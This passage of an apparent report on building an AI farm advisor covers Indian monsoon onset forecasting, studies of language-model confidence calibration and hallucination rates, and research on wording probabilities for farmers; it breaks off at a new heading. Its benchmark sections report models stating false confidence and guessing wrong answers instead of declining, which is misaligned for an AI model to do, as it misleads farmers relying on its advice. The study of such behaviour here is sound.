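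Seasonal forecasts only shift the odds. India's official forecast for June to September 2026 was 90% of average rain, with an 84% chance of a below-normal season or worse (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026, *When the rains miss 'Ashar'*). One reason for the forecast was El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that tends to weaken the monsoon. But a minister told parliament that rainfall was below normal in only 7 of the 16 El Niño years since 1950 (IANS, 2026, *IMD forecast of El Nino helped govt prepare for weak monsoon*).

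A national rainfall total also hides large local differences. Hindustan Times' *Vast swathes of farmlands still short of rain despite late spells* (2026) reported that the national shortfall had eased by 21 August, but 117 of the 262 districts that officials had listed as vulnerable to a weak monsoon were still short of rain. A seasonal forecast is more useful for choosing in April between a crop that needs a lot of water and one that tolerates drought than for picking a sowing day in June.

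### India's monsoon forecasts, step by step

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent monsoon onset forecasts to 38 million farmers in 13 states. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues produced the probabilities in those forecasts and describe their method in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026).

They first defined local onset as the first day of the first five-day wet spell that brings at least as much rain as a typical wet spell there. No ten-day period with less than 5 mm of rain may follow within the next 30 days. Onset also can't come before the India Meteorological Department (IMD) has declared the monsoon's arrival in Kerala, in the far south. The team added this last condition after farmers in focus groups said they didn't generally regard rain in April or May as monsoon rain.

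The dry-spell condition makes the definition useful for sowing but makes onset hard to forecast. Forecasting onset 15 days ahead requires predicting rainfall 45 days ahead, which current AI weather models can't do with any skill.

The next step was a better base rate. A fixed base rate comes from past onset dates alone, and it becomes misleading as a season runs late. By 26 June, it may imply that the rains have probably already started, when any farmer can see that they haven't. The team's "evolving expectations" model removes the dates that have already passed and rescales the rest:

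chance of onset next week, given none so far = (base rate for next week) / (base rate for any date after today).

For an area in central India, the fixed base rate gives a 9% chance that the rains start in the week after 26 June. If they haven't started by then, the updated chance is 42%. It is higher because it excludes years when the rains have already started, leaving only about 21% of years there (9 ÷ 42).

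This updated base rate uses no weather forecast, yet it scored better than raw NeuralGCM probabilities, which were overconfident. Correcting the overconfidence helped, but the updated base rate still scored better over all four weeks combined. Sending farmers NeuralGCM's output at the longer lead times would therefore have given them a worse estimate than they could work out from past years and a look at the field.

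The team combined the two kinds of information in a model that estimates the chance that onset will come in each of the next four weeks, or later. Its inputs are the updated base rate, the wettest five days that AIFS and NeuralGCM each predict in each week, and the driest ten days. The team used multinomial logistic regression, a statistical method, to set the weight of each input from past seasons, and the weights differ by week. A prediction of heavy rain next week can strongly affect the estimate, while a prediction for the fourth week has less weight than the base rate.

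The weights also depend on the time of year. A predicted wet spell raises the estimated chance of onset more when lasting rain usually begins than when early rain often fails. This allows for dry spells that the weather models can't forecast 45 days ahead. The regression also calibrates the probabilities by fitting them to how often onset actually followed.

The team tested the blend on three periods, using the Brier score:

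| Period | Improvement on the fixed base rate | Improvement on the updated base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2024 | 5–10% over four weeks; about 25% in the first week | About 15% in the first week, shrinking but still positive in the fourth |
| 1965–1978 | Smaller than in 2000–2024 | Positive up to the third week |
| 2025 | About 20% over four weeks | Positive |

The right-hand column matters more to a farmer. In the first week, about 10 percentage points of the apparent 25% improvement come just from knowing that the rains haven't started. An operator that compares its forecasts only with a fixed base rate will overstate how much they help.

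None of the three tests is ideal. For 2000–2024, the team scored each year with a blend fitted to the other years, but the AI weather models had trained on most of that period. They hadn't trained on 1965–1978, but observations from before the satellite era gave them poorer starting conditions. Their skill today may lie between the results for those two periods.

The 2025 result is the most impressive but also the least informative. The monsoon reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, then stalled from 29 May for more than two weeks. The blend was about as accurate as usual, but its advantage looked larger because the fixed base rate did badly in such an odd year. The result also comes from a single season in which only 28 areas received forecasts.

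Masiwal and colleagues also considered practical matters when choosing weather models. They left out GenCast, one of the better performers, because it needs about 100 times as much computing as the others and they couldn't test it on enough past years. They rejected FuXi partly because in some summers it never predicted an onset. For an advisor's operator, a slightly less accurate model that has been tested on many past years is the safer source.

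### Forecasting false onsets, and the 2026 block forecasts

A farmer with newly moist soil worries about whether this rain is a false start, which is a more specific question than the date of onset. In *Operational benchmarking of AI and NWP models for false monsoon onset prediction*, Gupta, Aitken and colleagues (2026) tested how well the same seven models predict false starts. They compared the forecasts with a base rate of false onsets from 124 years of rain-gauge records. In the core monsoon zone, ensemble forecasts beat that base rate at all lead times up to 30 days. Forecasts that gave a plain yes or no were good for the first ten days and weaker after that.

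The models predicted well-known false onsets well when they reproduced the winds behind those onsets, a brief monsoon-like flow that then collapsed. This suggests that their skill comes from real physical signals. But the higher probabilities were again overconfident, so a raw 80% chance of a false onset is not yet reliable enough to send to anyone.

In May 2026 IMD launched its own onset forecasts for 3,196 blocks, the administrative units below the district, in 15 states and one union territory. According to Rediff's *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (2026), the system combines conventional weather models with AI and issues probabilities every Wednesday for up to four weeks ahead. Its definition of onset resembles the one from 2025, requiring five days of continuous rain and no long dry spell in the following 30 days. The agriculture ministry planned to share the forecasts through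 software interfaces, which would let an AI advisor look them up. A separate pilot in Uttar Pradesh forecasts rainfall on a 1 km grid up to ten days ahead, which is more useful for timing spraying and harvest.

IMD gives the error of the block forecasts as around four days. An advisor shouldn't turn that into a probability, as the 2026 forecast for Kerala shows. IMD predicted that the monsoon would arrive there on 26 May, with a margin of four days. It came on 4 June, five days outside that margin, as Deccan Chronicle's *Monsoon* (2026) reported.

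How unusual that miss was depends on what "four days" means. If errors follow a bell curve, a miss of nine days or more should happen about once in 40 forecasts if four days is their standard deviation, and about once in 14 if it is their average size. The block system already produces probabilities for each week, so the advisor should use those.

### From the forecast to the field

A calibrated forecast can still be wrong for the farmer who receives it, because it may describe a much larger area than the farm. The 2025 forecasts covered areas of two degrees by two degrees, about 200 km on each side, and the benchmark used areas twice as wide. Average rainfall over such an area can pass the 5 mm threshold while a particular village gets nothing, so dry spells are generally more common in one field than in the forecast for the area. The 2025 program reduced the problem by leaving out areas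 where onset dates vary a lot from place to place.

Forecasts for smaller areas help only if they are accurate. An operator can check this by taking all the past occasions when the forecast gave, say, a 20% chance of a dry spell and counting how often the nearest rain gauge recorded one. If it recorded one 30% of the time, the advisor should use 30% for farms near that gauge when the forecast gives 20%.

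News about the monsoon can mislead farmers more than a coarse grid does. The monsoon's arrival in Kerala makes headlines, but Aitken and colleagues note that its date has little correlation with when the rains start in the rest of India. In 2025, a farmer in central India who sowed because the monsoon had reached Kerala early would have faced a dry spell of two to three weeks. If a farmer asks whether the monsoon has come, the advisor should answer for that farmer's block.

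Forecasts also go out of date. By Tuesday, the first week of last Wednesday's forecast is nearly over. Suppose that forecast gave a 30% chance of onset in the first week and 28% in the second, and onset hasn't come. The chance for the second week is then 28/70, or 40%, by the same calculation that updates the base rate. Using 40% is better than repeating the old 28%, but a new forecast would be better still.

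The farmer may also know that the rains have begun before the forecast system does. In 2025, forecasts kept going out until IMD had declared that the monsoon had reached at least half of an area, and IMD's declaration doesn't depend on local rain alone. In five areas, a forecast of onset went out one to three days after the rains had begun. An advisor can avoid this by asking, "Has it rained properly at your place yet?"

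The hardest mismatch to notice is in how the event is defined. The same group of researchers used two definitions of onset. The blended forecasts excluded rain followed by a long dry spell, while the benchmark counted the first good wet spell after 2 June, whatever followed it. The benchmark's rule removes about 74% of false onsets, but a farmer who sows on one of the rest still loses the crop. Seedlings in sandy soil may also die after seven dry days, while a dry spell must last ten days to count as a false onset.

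An advisor can also make this mistake when it answers the question about sowing today. If the forecast gives a 60% chance that onset falls this week, the other 40% includes seasons in which this week's rain never amounts to a proper wet spell, as well as seasons in which it does but the rain then fails. The 40% is therefore not the chance that a dry spell will kill the seedlings. For the sowing decision, the advisor needs the chance of a damaging dry spell given the rain that has already fallen, which is closer to what Gupta and colleagues studied.

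The operator should store each probability with the exact event, the area and dates it covers, the time of issue, and the test results for that region and lead time. Without these details, the language model can't check whether the probability applies to the farmer's question.

### When there is no skilful forecast

For many places and lead times, no forecast will have beaten the updated base rate. In those cases, the advisor should give the farmer the updated base rate and say that it comes from past years.

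Suppose the nearest gauge has 30 years of records, and the rains began after 26 June in eight of those years. In three of those eight, they began within the following week. If it is 26 June and the rains haven't started, the updated base rate for the coming week is about 3 in 8, or 38%. The fixed base rate would be 3 in 30, or 10%. Eight years is a small sample, so 38% is a rough estimate. Aitken and colleagues make such figures steadier by spreading each past onset date over the days around it. They also found that the updated base rate loses skill when it is based on fewer years, though the full blend loses much less. This is encouraging for regions such as East Africa, where rainfall records may be shorter than India's.

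The farmer needs to know that the figure is a base rate, which contains no information about this year's weather. If the advisor presents it as a forecast, a farmer who already had roughly that figure in mind may take it as new evidence and become too confident. Knowing the source also helps the farmer decide whether to wait, because there may be good reason to hold off if a forecast is due on Wednesday.

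Sometimes the advisor won't have even a base rate, because the connection to the forecast service has failed or no nearby gauge has a usable record. It should then tell the farmer it has no figure for that place, and the language model should not make one up.

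## How well language models judge and express their own confidence

An AI advisor that looks up a weather probability still has to supply other facts, such as how long a spray takes to dry or how much to apply. Some of those facts will be wrong, and the farmer needs to know which to check. The language model therefore has to distinguish its reliable statements from its doubtful ones and make the difference clear in its reply.

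### Two doubts about one spray

Suppose a farmer asks at noon whether to spray a fungicide. The forecast gives a 10% chance that rain will start by 2 p.m. and a 20% chance that it will start between 2 and 6 p.m. Once the spray is rainfast, rain no longer washes it off the leaves. The language model's answer is that this product needs two hours to become rainfast, but some products need six.

"I'm not sure you should spray" doesn't tell the farmer whether the doubt is about the weather or the product. A better reply would be "The forecast gives a 30% chance of rain by six o'clock. I'm sure I've read it correctly. I'm less sure that this product is rainfast in two hours, so I'd check the label."

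Combining the two doubts into one number would hide something useful. If the product needs two hours, the chance of losing the spray is 10%, and if it needs six, the chance is 30%. An advisor with 80% confidence in the two-hour figure could combine these into

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%.

A farmer who would postpone spraying only if the risk exceeded 25% would go ahead at 14%. But reading the label takes a minute and would show whether the risk is 10% or 30%, and at 30% the farmer would postpone. The 14% also depends on the model's 80% confidence being accurate. If only half of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are right, the combined risk is 20%.

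### Confidence stated as a number

Language models tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, made by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, on six sets of questions. The researchers published their plan before running the study. The models had to state the probability that each answer was correct. On average they stated 88% and were right 79% of the time.

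That nine-point gap hides much larger errors in both directions:

| Task | Model | Average stated confidence | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles from a law school admission test | GPT-4o | 86% | 36% |
| Logic puzzles from a law school admission test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% | 97% |
| Judging a ready-made answer | Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 52% |
| Judging a ready-made answer | GPT-o3 | 54% | 52% |
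| Reading comprehension | GPT-o3 | 76% | 98% |

The researchers also gave models ready-made answers, presented each one as the model's own, and asked how likely it was to be correct. About half of the answers were deliberately false, yet Claude Sonnet 4 gave very high confidence on average. This is worrying for any advisor that relies on a model to check its own work.

Michael and colleagues also built LifeEval, a test that can vary the difficulty without changing the kind of question. It gives a model an American's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables supply the actual probability. For the one-year range, the hardest version, the models stated 34.2% on average, while the actual figure was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, they stated 80.5%, while the actual figure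 was 92.0%.

Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard-easy effect. It appears whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does. Suppose a farm advisor gets 95% of common questions right and 55% of unusual ones, and receives three common questions for every unusual one, so it is right 85% of the time overall. If it states 85% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated on average, but the farmer can't use that figure to decide which answers to check.

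LifeEval's questions are more like weather questions than trivia, because nobody can know when a person will die and the best answer is a probability based on past records. If the same pattern holds for rainfall, a model asked for the exact day the rains will start will be far too confident in its guess. This is another reason to retrieve weather probabilities from a tested forecast.

Models that reason at length before answering did much better on LifeEval. Among the five that their makers sell as reasoning models, the correlation between stated confidence and the actual probability averaged 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other six. Claude Haiku 3, a small, older model, stated about 80% confidence on average, although its guesses had only a 53% chance of being right, and its confidence hardly changed with question difficulty.

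Some of that advantage may come from memory, since the life tables are public. Michael and colleagues found strong signs that DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had used specific figures from them in about 71% of their answers. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed such signs in only one of 751 answers, and its average confidence of 53% was still close to its score of 54%. On the logic puzzles, the same model stated 81% confidence and got 42% right, so good calibration on one task is weak evidence of good calibration on another.

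Today's best models are newer than any of these and may well do better. An operator that runs a small, cheap model to serve millions of farmers has less reason to expect that improvement.

Confidence is harder to judge when the advisor works through several steps, such as finding the village, fetching the forecast, identifying the product and looking up its drying time. If each step is right 95% of the time, all four will be right 81% of the time if the errors are unrelated, but 95% of the time if the errors always occur together. Confidence in the separate steps is therefore not enough to determine how much to trust the final answer. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The models' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a simple baseline that used only the number of steps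 taken. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps.

### Guessing when the model does not know

A model can also show doubt by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reports a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it can't answer correctly. These rates vary widely. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and 11% and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. In November, the company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The Anthropic and OpenAI models ran at their maximum effort settings.

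These rates are easy to misread. A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of Astra's answers were wrong. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, the paper that introduced the test, define the rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions declined).

The calculation covers only the questions to which the model did not give a fully correct answer. It gives the share of these that the model answered wrongly, rather than declining to answer or getting the answer partly right.

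Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 11% of the rest, or about 5% of the total. The company also publishes a net score, which the original paper defines as the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. If the company still calculates it that way, Claude Opus 5.5's score of 48 implies that it was right on about 65% of the questions and wrong on about 17%. By that estimate, Opus answered more questions correctly than Carbon, but about one in five of its definite answers was wrong, compared with about one in 14 of Carbon's. Astra's accuracy was second only to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so a model can have both a high guessing rate and broad knowledge.

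For farm advice, a lower guessing rate may matter more than wider knowledge, because an advisor that recognizes a gap in its knowledge can look the fact up or send the farmer to the label. In 2025 tests by Jackson and colleagues, the small model Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but its guessing rate of 26% was among the lowest. They suggest that such models may suit systems that can pass a question to an outside tool.

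The models took the test without search or other tools, so the rates don't show how often an advisor with a good product database would be wrong. The original instructions told models that saying they didn't know was better than answering wrongly, so they may guess more in ordinary use without that instruction. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version, which has 3,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software, but agriculture is not one of the main fields.

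The rate doesn't measure stated confidence either. Under the original grading rules, a reply that admits ignorance and then offers a possible answer counts as declining. A wrong answer may also come from a false fact the model learned rather than from a guess, and telling the model to answer only when it is confident won't prevent that kind of error.

Declining to answer more often reduces errors. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compared two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, that each answered 38.8% of its questions acceptably. Llama declined more often and was wrong on 30% of the questions, while Gemma was wrong on 59%. But GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions, and a farmer turned away that often would probably stop asking. *KGHaluBench* recommends that models also explain where to find reliable information when they decline. For the fungicide, that means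 the label or a named local extension office.

A model can admit ignorance and still give false information in the same reply. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about things that don't exist and inspected 64 replies in which the models had rightly declined to answer. Of these, 23 also made specific claims about related subjects, and 11 of those included false information. An AI advisor could make the same mistake by admitting that it doesn't recognize a pesticide and then giving the wrong dose for one with a similar name.

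### What people hear

Information about a model's uncertainty helps the farmer only if the reply conveys it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared three language models' internal confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. Internal confidence was the probability that a model assigned to its chosen answer, or to that answer being true, which users don't normally see. The 301 participants, all native English speakers in the United States, read a question and the model's explanation, then estimated how likely the answer was to be correct.

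People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. The models' internal confidence figures also separated right answers from wrong ones better than people did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations at three lengths and three levels of expressed confidence. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates came closer to the models' actual accuracy, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In these matched explanations, low-confidence answers opened with an expression of doubt.

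The models in these experiments are now old, but the effect of length comes from how readers respond, and newer models can write longer and more fluent explanations. Most participants knew little about the subjects of the harder questions. Many farmers will know as little about an unfamiliar chemical, though they know their own fields far better. Three paragraphs on how a fungicide works may therefore make a wrong drying time more convincing.

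Supporting evidence can also make people more confident when they are wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true, some with a model's explanation and some with passages found by a search. With this help, their confidence was high when they judged correctly, but it still averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they were wrong. The passages made people more confident than the explanations did, whether they were right or wrong. An advisor should still cite its sources so that a farmer or extension worker can check them, but citations alone won't stop people from trusting a wrong answer.

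People trust an AI's answer less when it says "I'm not sure." In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its replies included a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They seem to have improved because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

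Another reason for a farm advisor to use the first person is that it separates gaps in the advisor's knowledge from uncertainty about the weather. "It's not clear whether the spray will hold" could express doubt about the rain or the product, while "I'm not sure how long this product takes to dry" refers only to what the advisor knows. The advisor should state the chance of rain separately, without "I'm not sure" in front of it.

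Hedging every answer would not help a farmer decide which ones to check. Suppose an advisor makes 100 claims, of which 20 are wrong, and a farmer has time to check 30. If the advisor hedges all 100, the farmer has to choose at random which to check and will find about six errors. If it hedges only 30, and those include 15 of the errors, the farmer can check those 30 and find all 15. About 93% of the 70 unhedged claims would be correct.

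### Testing confidence on farm questions

None of these general results shows how much to trust a model's confidence about rice, fungicides or sowing dates in Bihar. Singh and colleagues check farm answers against expert-approved facts, which tests whether the advice is correct but not whether the model's stated confidence matches how often its answers are correct.

An operator with expert-reviewed answers can test whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Digital Green's reviewers, for example, have checked more than 25,000 question-and-answer pairs from India, Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria. The operator could have the model state its confidence in each factual claim before an expert marks the claim right or wrong. If claims about drying times made with 90% confidence are right only 75% of the time, the operator can lower the stated figure to 75%. If claims made with 60% confidence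 are also right 75% of the time, the model's confidence doesn't help separate right claims from wrong ones on that topic, and the advisor should look up the drying time or refer the farmer to the label.

When choosing what to review, Digital Green gives priority to answers in which the model had low confidence and to questions that are common, unusual or previously flagged by reviewers. Reviewing low-confidence answers is a sensible way to find errors, but a test of calibration also needs a random sample of confident answers, because a confident mistake about a dose is the kind farmers are least likely to check.

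The operator should also test each language separately. Michael et al. and Jackson et al. both used English questions, so a model that passed their tests could still be overconfident in Telugu or Swahili. Training can improve calibration, but the operator would need to retest afterwards, since a model's confidence can change along with its answers.

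## How to word a probability so that it is understood

Even when a probability is trustworthy, its wording may well affect what a farmer does. An advisor could report the same forecast as "A dry spell is possible", "There is a 30% chance of a dry spell" or "Three in ten seasons that start like this turn dry".

The broadest guide is *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities* (Ripberger, Bell and colleagues, 2020), a systematic review supported by the US National Weather Service. It covers 327 studies of how probabilities affect people's decisions to protect themselves. Nearly all the studies that made the comparison found that people decided better, trusted the forecast more or understood it better when it gave a probability than when it gave a prediction without one. The journal version, *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts* (2022),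 concludes that average people can use probabilities if forecasters present them carefully.

Ripberger and colleagues also graded the studies. Studies of whether people understand and use probabilities scored well, but studies of words and phrases scored poorly. The case for giving a probability is therefore stronger than the case for any particular wording.

Craig, Taylor and colleagues (2025) summarized 17 earlier reviews of risk communication in *Communicating uncertain climate futures*. Most of the reviews were about health, and although the team searched specifically for African studies, the underlying research came mainly from North America and Europe.

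### What a number adds to a forecast

Susan Joslyn's laboratory at the University of Washington tested the value of probabilities with a game in which students managed a road-maintenance company. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes one version with 304 participants, the best of whom won a little real money. On each of 120 winter days, they saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature and chose whether to salt the roads for $1,000. If the roads froze unsalted, the company paid a $6,000 penalty. This is the cost-loss problem with a threshold of 1/6, so salting saves money on average when the chance of freezing is above about 17%.

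One group saw only the expected temperature. Another also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, and a third saw it as a number of days, such as "20 out of 100 days like this". A fourth group got recommendations instead. The forecasts were off by an average of 3.3°F in half of the trials and 6.5°F in the other half. The results below are for students who saw the more accurate forecasts first. Losses are averages per decision, compared with the best possible choices.

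| Forecast | Loss with accurate forecasts | Loss with poor forecasts | Trust, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 2.1 |
| With a percentage | $91 | $355 | 2.6 |
| With "out of 100 days" | $89 | $320 | 2.8 |

The probabilities saved more money when the forecasts were poor. They also raised trust. Trust still fell when the forecasts got worse, and LeClerc found no significant difference between the groups in how far it fell. Among students who saw the poor forecasts first, the probabilities made no significant difference to decisions or trust. A farmer whose first few forecasts from an advisor are badly wrong might likewise benefit less from later ones.

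Percentages led to worse decisions when the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%. Salting was the better choice in that range, but students who saw the percentage left the roads unsalted 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only a temperature. Perhaps "20%" sounded safe. Only two of the 155 students shown probabilities said they had compared the cost of salting with the penalty. A farmer who would lose a year's income to a dry spell could make the same mistake, so even with a clear number, someone still has to work out how likely the dry spell must be before it is worth acting on.

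### Number or word

People attach very different numbers to words such as "likely". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "likely" as a chance of at least 66% and "unlikely" as at most 33%. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu et al., 2014) tested how people in about two dozen countries, across 17 languages, understood such terms. Readers generally took them to mean something closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Putting the numerical range next to the word brought their interpretations closer to the definitions, but many were still wrong.

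Suppose an advisor calls a dry spell unlikely, meaning 10%, and the farmer takes it to mean 35%. In the earlier planting example, a risk-neutral farmer would then wait to sow, because 35% is above the 30% threshold. But at the true 10%, sowing earns an average of $460 a hectare and waiting earns $380, so the misunderstanding costs the farmer an average of $80 a hectare.

The meaning of a phrase also depends on what is at stake. Ripberger and colleagues give the example of someone who takes a "slight chance" of showers to mean 1–5% but would probably take a slight chance of a hurricane to mean 10–15%. A farmer with cut grain on the ground may hear more danger in "a slight chance of rain" than a neighbour whose crop is already in the barn. Words also leave more room for wishful thinking. Several studies in the review found that people interpret verbal probabilities to fit what they already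 believe more than they do with numbers.

Numbers also suit people who act at different thresholds, which no single meaning of "likely" could do. *Promoting the use of probabilistic weather forecasts through a dialogue between scientists* (Fundel, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) cites a survey of German emergency managers about a hypothetical storm. About 30% of them would start preparing at a 50% chance, and about 35% at a 70% chance.

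A much larger test had a similar result. *Communicating Probability Forecasts* (Mylne, 2023), a review for Britain's Met Office, describes an online game in which more than 8,000 people ran an imaginary ice-cream business. Players did better when the rain forecast gave a figure such as 40% than when it gave a symbol or a rating of high, medium or low.

Ripberger and colleagues recommend using a number and a word together, with the number first if understanding is especially important. They also suggest labels such as "low" and "high". Those labels can harm farm decisions, because a 22% chance is low for one of the two neighbours in the planting example and too high for the other. Comparing the chance with the base rate is safer. The advisor could say "There is a 30% chance of a dry spell, which is higher than usual for early June" instead of "A dry spell is possible."

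Mylne reports that "30% probability" puts some people off because it sounds mathematical, while "30% chance" doesn't. A general disclaimer also can't replace a number. The American review found that broad statements that the future can't be known can reduce trust in a forecast, and language models readily produce such statements.

### Percentage or "3 years in 10"

Gerd Gigerenzer and other specialists in risk communication have long recommended frequencies, such as "3 in 10", especially for medical risks. The weather studies don't show a consistent advantage for either frequencies or percentages. Ripberger and colleagues prefer percentages because fractions sometimes confuse people. In the road-salting game, the group given frequencies lost slightly less than the group given percentages, but the difference was not statistically significant.

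People in Britain seem to prefer percentages to frequencies. In interviews and focus groups for the Met Office, people called "1 in 10" a long-winded way of saying 10%, and in a small study of British students, 90% liked percentages while 33% liked frequencies. But preference is weak evidence of understanding, and these people already knew percentages from school and everyday forecasts.

A farmer with less schooling may find it easier to count seasons than to interpret a percentage. In PICSA, a training approach that researchers at the University of Reading developed with African extension services, farmers look at a graph of local rainfall with one mark for each year and count the years that would have suited a particular crop. This gives them practice in thinking about "3 years in 10", but its use in training doesn't prove that frequencies work better than percentages in a phone message.

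"6 years in 10" sounds like a record of past years. If past years give a 30% chance of a dry spell and this week's forecast raises it to 60%, that record would be false. "Out of 10 seasons that start like this one, I'd expect about 6 to turn dry" is longer but correct. When the advisor has only a base rate, "It happened in 9 of the last 30 years" is better still, because it gives the source of the figure.

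Ripberger and colleagues advise writing frequencies as "1 in X", for example "1 in 5" instead of "20 in 100", but their evidence is mixed. In one study they describe, pregnant women who read "1 in X" felt more at risk but understood the risk no better. The format is also awkward for a farmer who hears a new forecast every week. When the risk rises from "1 in 5" to "1 in 3", the second number falls, whereas a rise from "2 in 10" to "3 in 10" is easy to follow. Giving every chance out of ten is probably the better rule for an advisor.

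### Naming the event, the place and the period

A precise number can still mislead people who don't know what it refers to. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in public places in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what that forecast meant. The options were rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, and the correct reading, rain on 30% of days like tomorrow.

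About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose the correct reading of a 30% chance of rain, which is that it will rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. Only a fifth to a third did in the four European cities, where the most common answer was that it would rain 30% of the time. Respondents in those cities most often chose the correct reading as the least appropriate of the three. One in Milan said, "A percentage of days is most absurd." Asked to explain the forecast in their own words, some people thought that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain, and a woman in Berlin said that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black.

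How long people had been exposed to rain probabilities explained little about how well they understood them. New York's media had given the probabilities since 1965 and Dutch forecasts since 1975, yet people in Amsterdam mostly misread them. A guide on the Dutch weather institute's website may have added to the confusion by matching a 30–70% chance with rain "in some places". *How well do Germans understand weather risks* (2020) reports a survey in which only a fifth of respondents knew what a 30% chance of rain in Berlin meant.

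Misreading a chance of rain makes little difference to whether people take an umbrella. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people how high the chance would have to be before they took one, and the average answers for the three readings were all between 51% and 56%. The mistake could matter a great deal for sowing, because a farmer who applied the "time" reading to a 30% chance of a ten-day dry spell might expect three dry days out of ten, which seedlings can survive.

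Other researchers think these surveys underestimate the public's understanding. Ripberger and colleagues describe a study by Marie Juanchich and Miroslav Sirota in which most people chose the right meaning when the correct option said that 30% of computer simulations predicted rain. The participants seem to have understood the uncertainty but found the phrase "days like tomorrow" odd. But an advisor shouldn't copy the simulation wording, because after calibration a stated 30% may come from a forecast in which half of the simulations predicted rain.

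A forecast should specify the place as carefully as the event. The US National Weather Service defines the chance of rain as the chance at any given point in the forecast area, but people often explain it as the chance of rain somewhere in the area. The two probabilities can differ greatly. If ten villages each have a 30% chance of a shower, and the showers fall independently, the chance that at least one village gets rain is 97%. A farmer needs the chance for their own field, or for the smallest area around it that the forecast can support.

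People can also misread the period a probability covers. In two studies that Ripberger and colleagues cite, people told the chance of an event over a whole period tended to imagine it happening towards the end. A farmer who hears that a dry spell may start "in the next four weeks" might therefore feel safe for the first two. If the forecast has separate chances for each week, the advisor should give those, with dates.

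"There's a 30% chance it will turn dry" leaves out the place, the dates and what counts as dry. A fuller version is "There is a 30% chance that your village will go ten days or more without useful rain, starting between 8 and 21 June."

### A range or a single value

An advisor might give a range for the probability, such as "a 20% to 30% chance of a dry spell", or a range for the weather, such as "between 10 and 40 mm of rain". Ripberger and colleagues recommend a range of probabilities when a single figure isn't available or would suggest too much certainty. But a farmer whose threshold for acting is 25% can't tell from "20% to 30%" whether to act. If the operator has a calibrated figure, a single rounded number is more useful.

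Rounding does little harm in the middle of the scale. Some people in the Met Office research thought a figure such as 73% implied too much precision, and saying 30% when the best estimate is 27% adds only 0.0009 to the expected Brier score. But near zero, rounding can reverse a decision. A raisin grower who should protect the crop at a 3% chance of rain needs to hear "3%", because "almost no chance of rain" could lead them to leave it unprotected.

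Some people don't realize that a range for rainfall or dates expresses uncertainty. Joslyn and Savelli (2021), in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, call this the deterministic construal error. In their temperature experiments, some people who saw a drawing of the range of possible values for a single temperature thought its ends were the day's high and the night's low. This mistake was much less common when people got the same information in words.

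A farmer could similarly misread "The rains will come between 10 and 20 June" as a forecast of ten days of rain. "The first lasting rain will probably come on some day between 10 and 20 June, but 2 times in 10 it comes earlier or later" prevents that mistake and warns the farmer that the rain could come outside those dates. *Communications about uncertainty in scientific climate-related findings* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 89 studies and found that people understood ranges better when they saw both the lower and the upper number. Explaining why the finding was uncertain also helped.

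For most farm decisions, the chance of crossing a particular limit is more useful than a range. If 15 mm is enough to keep seedlings alive, a farmer can use "a 60% chance of at least 15 mm this week" directly, but would have to guess that chance from "5 to 40 mm". Experimental support for this is modest. In an early version of the road-salting game that Mylne describes, players made better decisions when they were told how uncertain each night's temperature was, but adding the chance of freezing didn't improve their decisions further.

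### The chance of the good or the bad outcome

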